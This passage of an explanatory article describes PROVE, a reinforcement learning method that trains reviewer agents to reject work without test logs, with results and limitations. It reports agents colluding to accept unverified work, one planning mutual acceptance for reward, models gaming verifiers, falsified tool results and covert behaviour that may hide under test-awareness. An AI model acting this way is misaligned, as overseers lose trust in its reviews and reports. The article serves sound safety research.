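A repaired channel also helps only if the evidence arrives. Cahyono's settings list log delivery as scripted, so the test shows how reviewers treat a log they have received, not whether their peers would send one. Luo and colleagues ran a version of the game in which the log fitted into the messages, but the agents had to send it themselves. With an untrained Qwen3.6, the complete log arrived before only half of the verdicts, and agents accepted without it in 47.5% of all verdicts. In the running example, the engineers should therefore give the reviewer the test logs directly instead of asking the writer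 to pass them on.

The unsolvable tasks at OpenAI created a similar conflict, since an agent could not succeed without cheating. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) use "goal pressure" to mean how strongly training rewards finishing a task compared with stopping or handing the decision back. They expect lower goal pressure to make violations rarer, though never impossible. A developer could lower it by rewarding honest reports that a task can't be done, but agents might then give up on tasks they could have solved.

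### How PROVE trains agents to wait for evidence

Sometimes the evidence won't arrive, and a reviewer then has to keep rejecting even though feedback keeps contradicting it. PROVE, the method Luo and colleagues introduced in November 2026, trains agents to do this. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. One round of training works as follows:

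1. Two copies of Qwen3.6-27B play the game for six episodes. They play each sequence of tasks four times with the character limit and four times without it. The agents see the usual points and feedback.
2. A program checks whether each reviewer received the complete log. It cuts the real log into pieces of 50 characters and looks for at least 99% of them, word for word, in the peer's messages.
3. The program gives each verdict a separate training reward, shown in the table below, which the agents do not see during the game.
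4. It also rewards the other turns according to what they affect. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, and a private reflection gets the reward of the same agent's next verdict. Each call an agent makes while solving its own task gets +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is not.
5. The method compares each turn with the same turn in the other three runs of those tasks. It makes turns with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

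| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns one point more than accepting, however good the peer is. A correct verdict made with the log earns more than that rejection, so agents still have a reason to send logs, read them and accept sound work. The reward needs no penalty that grows with p.

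The comparison in the last step matters because each run contains hundreds of turns. Suppose that at one point, without the log, three of four runs reject and one accepts. The average reward at that point is −0.25, so training strengthens the three rejections and weakens the acceptance. A method that gave each run a single score would strengthen every turn in the least collusive run, including any acceptances without evidence.

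If all four runs accept, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Training therefore needs episodes in which some agents still follow the rule and others have stopped. Six episodes are enough, because the untrained model first colludes between the second and the sixth. Training took 12 rounds, or 192 games, and changed only a small set of weights added to the model.

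Rewarding the agents for their own tasks kept what they learned about reviewing from damaging their other work. Luo and colleagues also trained a version without this reward. After four rounds, it solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for PROVE and 85.8% for the untrained model. It also colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for PROVE.

### What the training changed

Luo and colleagues tested the trained model on ten sequences of tasks it had not seen, over the original ten episodes. They then changed the wording of the rule and the message limit, without further training, and ran six episodes of each. The table shows the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

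| Test | Untrained | Trained with PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule and 200-character messages, ten episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Reworded rule, six episodes | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| 100-character messages, six episodes | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| 400-character messages, six episodes | 51.7% | 1.7% |

The improvement lasted beyond the six episodes used in training. In episodes seven to ten, the trained pairs colluded 2.5% of the time and the untrained pairs 97.5%. Task success was 86.5% after training and 87.0% before. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest loss is still possible.

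The trained agents still received the feedback that had misled them. Because they kept rejecting, they learned 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. The untrained agents then wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule in 78% of cases, and 72% of those reflections led to an acceptance without the log in the next episode. The trained agents wrote such reflections in 32% of cases and acted on 9% of them.

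Some of the old reasoning remained. In the only collusive episode after training, one agent had rejected seven times in a row, six of them wrongly. It then planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine, prioritizing reward maximization". Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with the same kind of partner. The partner hardly changed, still accepting without the log in 69% of its verdicts. The engineers in the running example might therefore need to train only the reviewer.

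These tests are less varied than they look, because the complete log never fitted into the messages under any of the changed limits, so rejecting was always the right verdict. When the log did fit, acceptances without a complete log fell more modestly, from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts. Some of the remaining acceptances are technicalities, since 36% of them came after a complete log in slightly different formatting and another 27% came after at least 90% of the log. The rest still make up about 12% of all verdicts.

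The trained reviewers were also not much better at recognising bad work. When the log could be sent, they accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, while untrained reviewers accepted 18 of 26 (calculated from the published percentages). Nearly all the improvement in rejecting faulty work came from the version in which they were supposed to reject everything. PROVE taught the model to require evidence, but there is little sign that it taught it to judge that evidence well. A reviewer trained this way would refuse a code change without test logs, but it might still approve one with a flaw that the logs don't make obvious.

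### What the method needs from its environment

PROVE needs a rule that states what evidence a decision requires, and a way to check that the evidence arrived that the agents can't control. Luo and colleagues give the example of approving code only after the tests pass. They accept that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess, such as a requirement that a design be easy to maintain.

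The check also has to be hard to cheat. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained against automatic checkers that learned to produce passing answers without the reasoning the checkers were meant to test. PROVE's check compares messages with the real log, so a reviewer's peer can't pass it by inventing a log. But it can't detect errors in the log itself, and METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of its transcripts. Luo and colleagues propose signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not edit. These could replace the present check without changing the reward, though nobody has yet tested PROVE with them.

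Another limitation is that the researchers knew the rule and the cause of the collusion in advance. Luo and colleagues say their trained weights enforce one game's rule, and they leave open whether a model could learn several such rules or apply one to a new setting. Cahyono similarly says of the repaired channel that the cause was built into the game and may be hard to pinpoint elsewhere. Engineers could look for rules that regularly make honest reviewers appear wrong. In the running example, a warning sign would be if most changes rejected for missing logs later proved sound.

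### Whether training would change a model that hides its coordination

Neither paper studied agents that set out to deceive their developers. Baum and colleagues argue that reward training can't guarantee honesty in such agents, because it penalizes only the violations that the training process detects. A model that always follows a rule and a model that follows it only where a violation would be detected both avoid penalties. If some tasks can be completed only through an undetected violation, training even favours the second model.

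PROVE avoids that last problem in its own game. A program checks every verdict, so an agent can't gain anything by secretly accepting without the log. But the training doesn't penalise a model for being willing to break the rule elsewhere. All the tests took place in the same game, so they can't show how the model would behave in a project where nobody checks whether the log arrived.

Baum and colleagues point to an earlier attempt to train out covert behaviour in o3, an OpenAI model. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases, but the model mentioned being tested 4.5% of the time, up from 2.3%, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. Good behaviour under observation therefore can't prove that a trained model is honest, though their argument doesn't imply that it is secretly dishonest. For a model like Qwen3.6, which drifted into collusion openly and explained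 why in its reflections, the results are still good evidence that training can change the behaviour.

When no gain should outweigh a rule, Baum and colleagues recommend making violations impossible instead of unattractive. In the running example, the software that merges code could refuse any approval until a separate machine had attached a complete test log, so the reviewer couldn't approve a change without evidence, whatever it had learned from feedback. But the software can't make the reviewer judge that log honestly, so a hidden signal could still lead it to approve code with a flaw that the tests don't cover.
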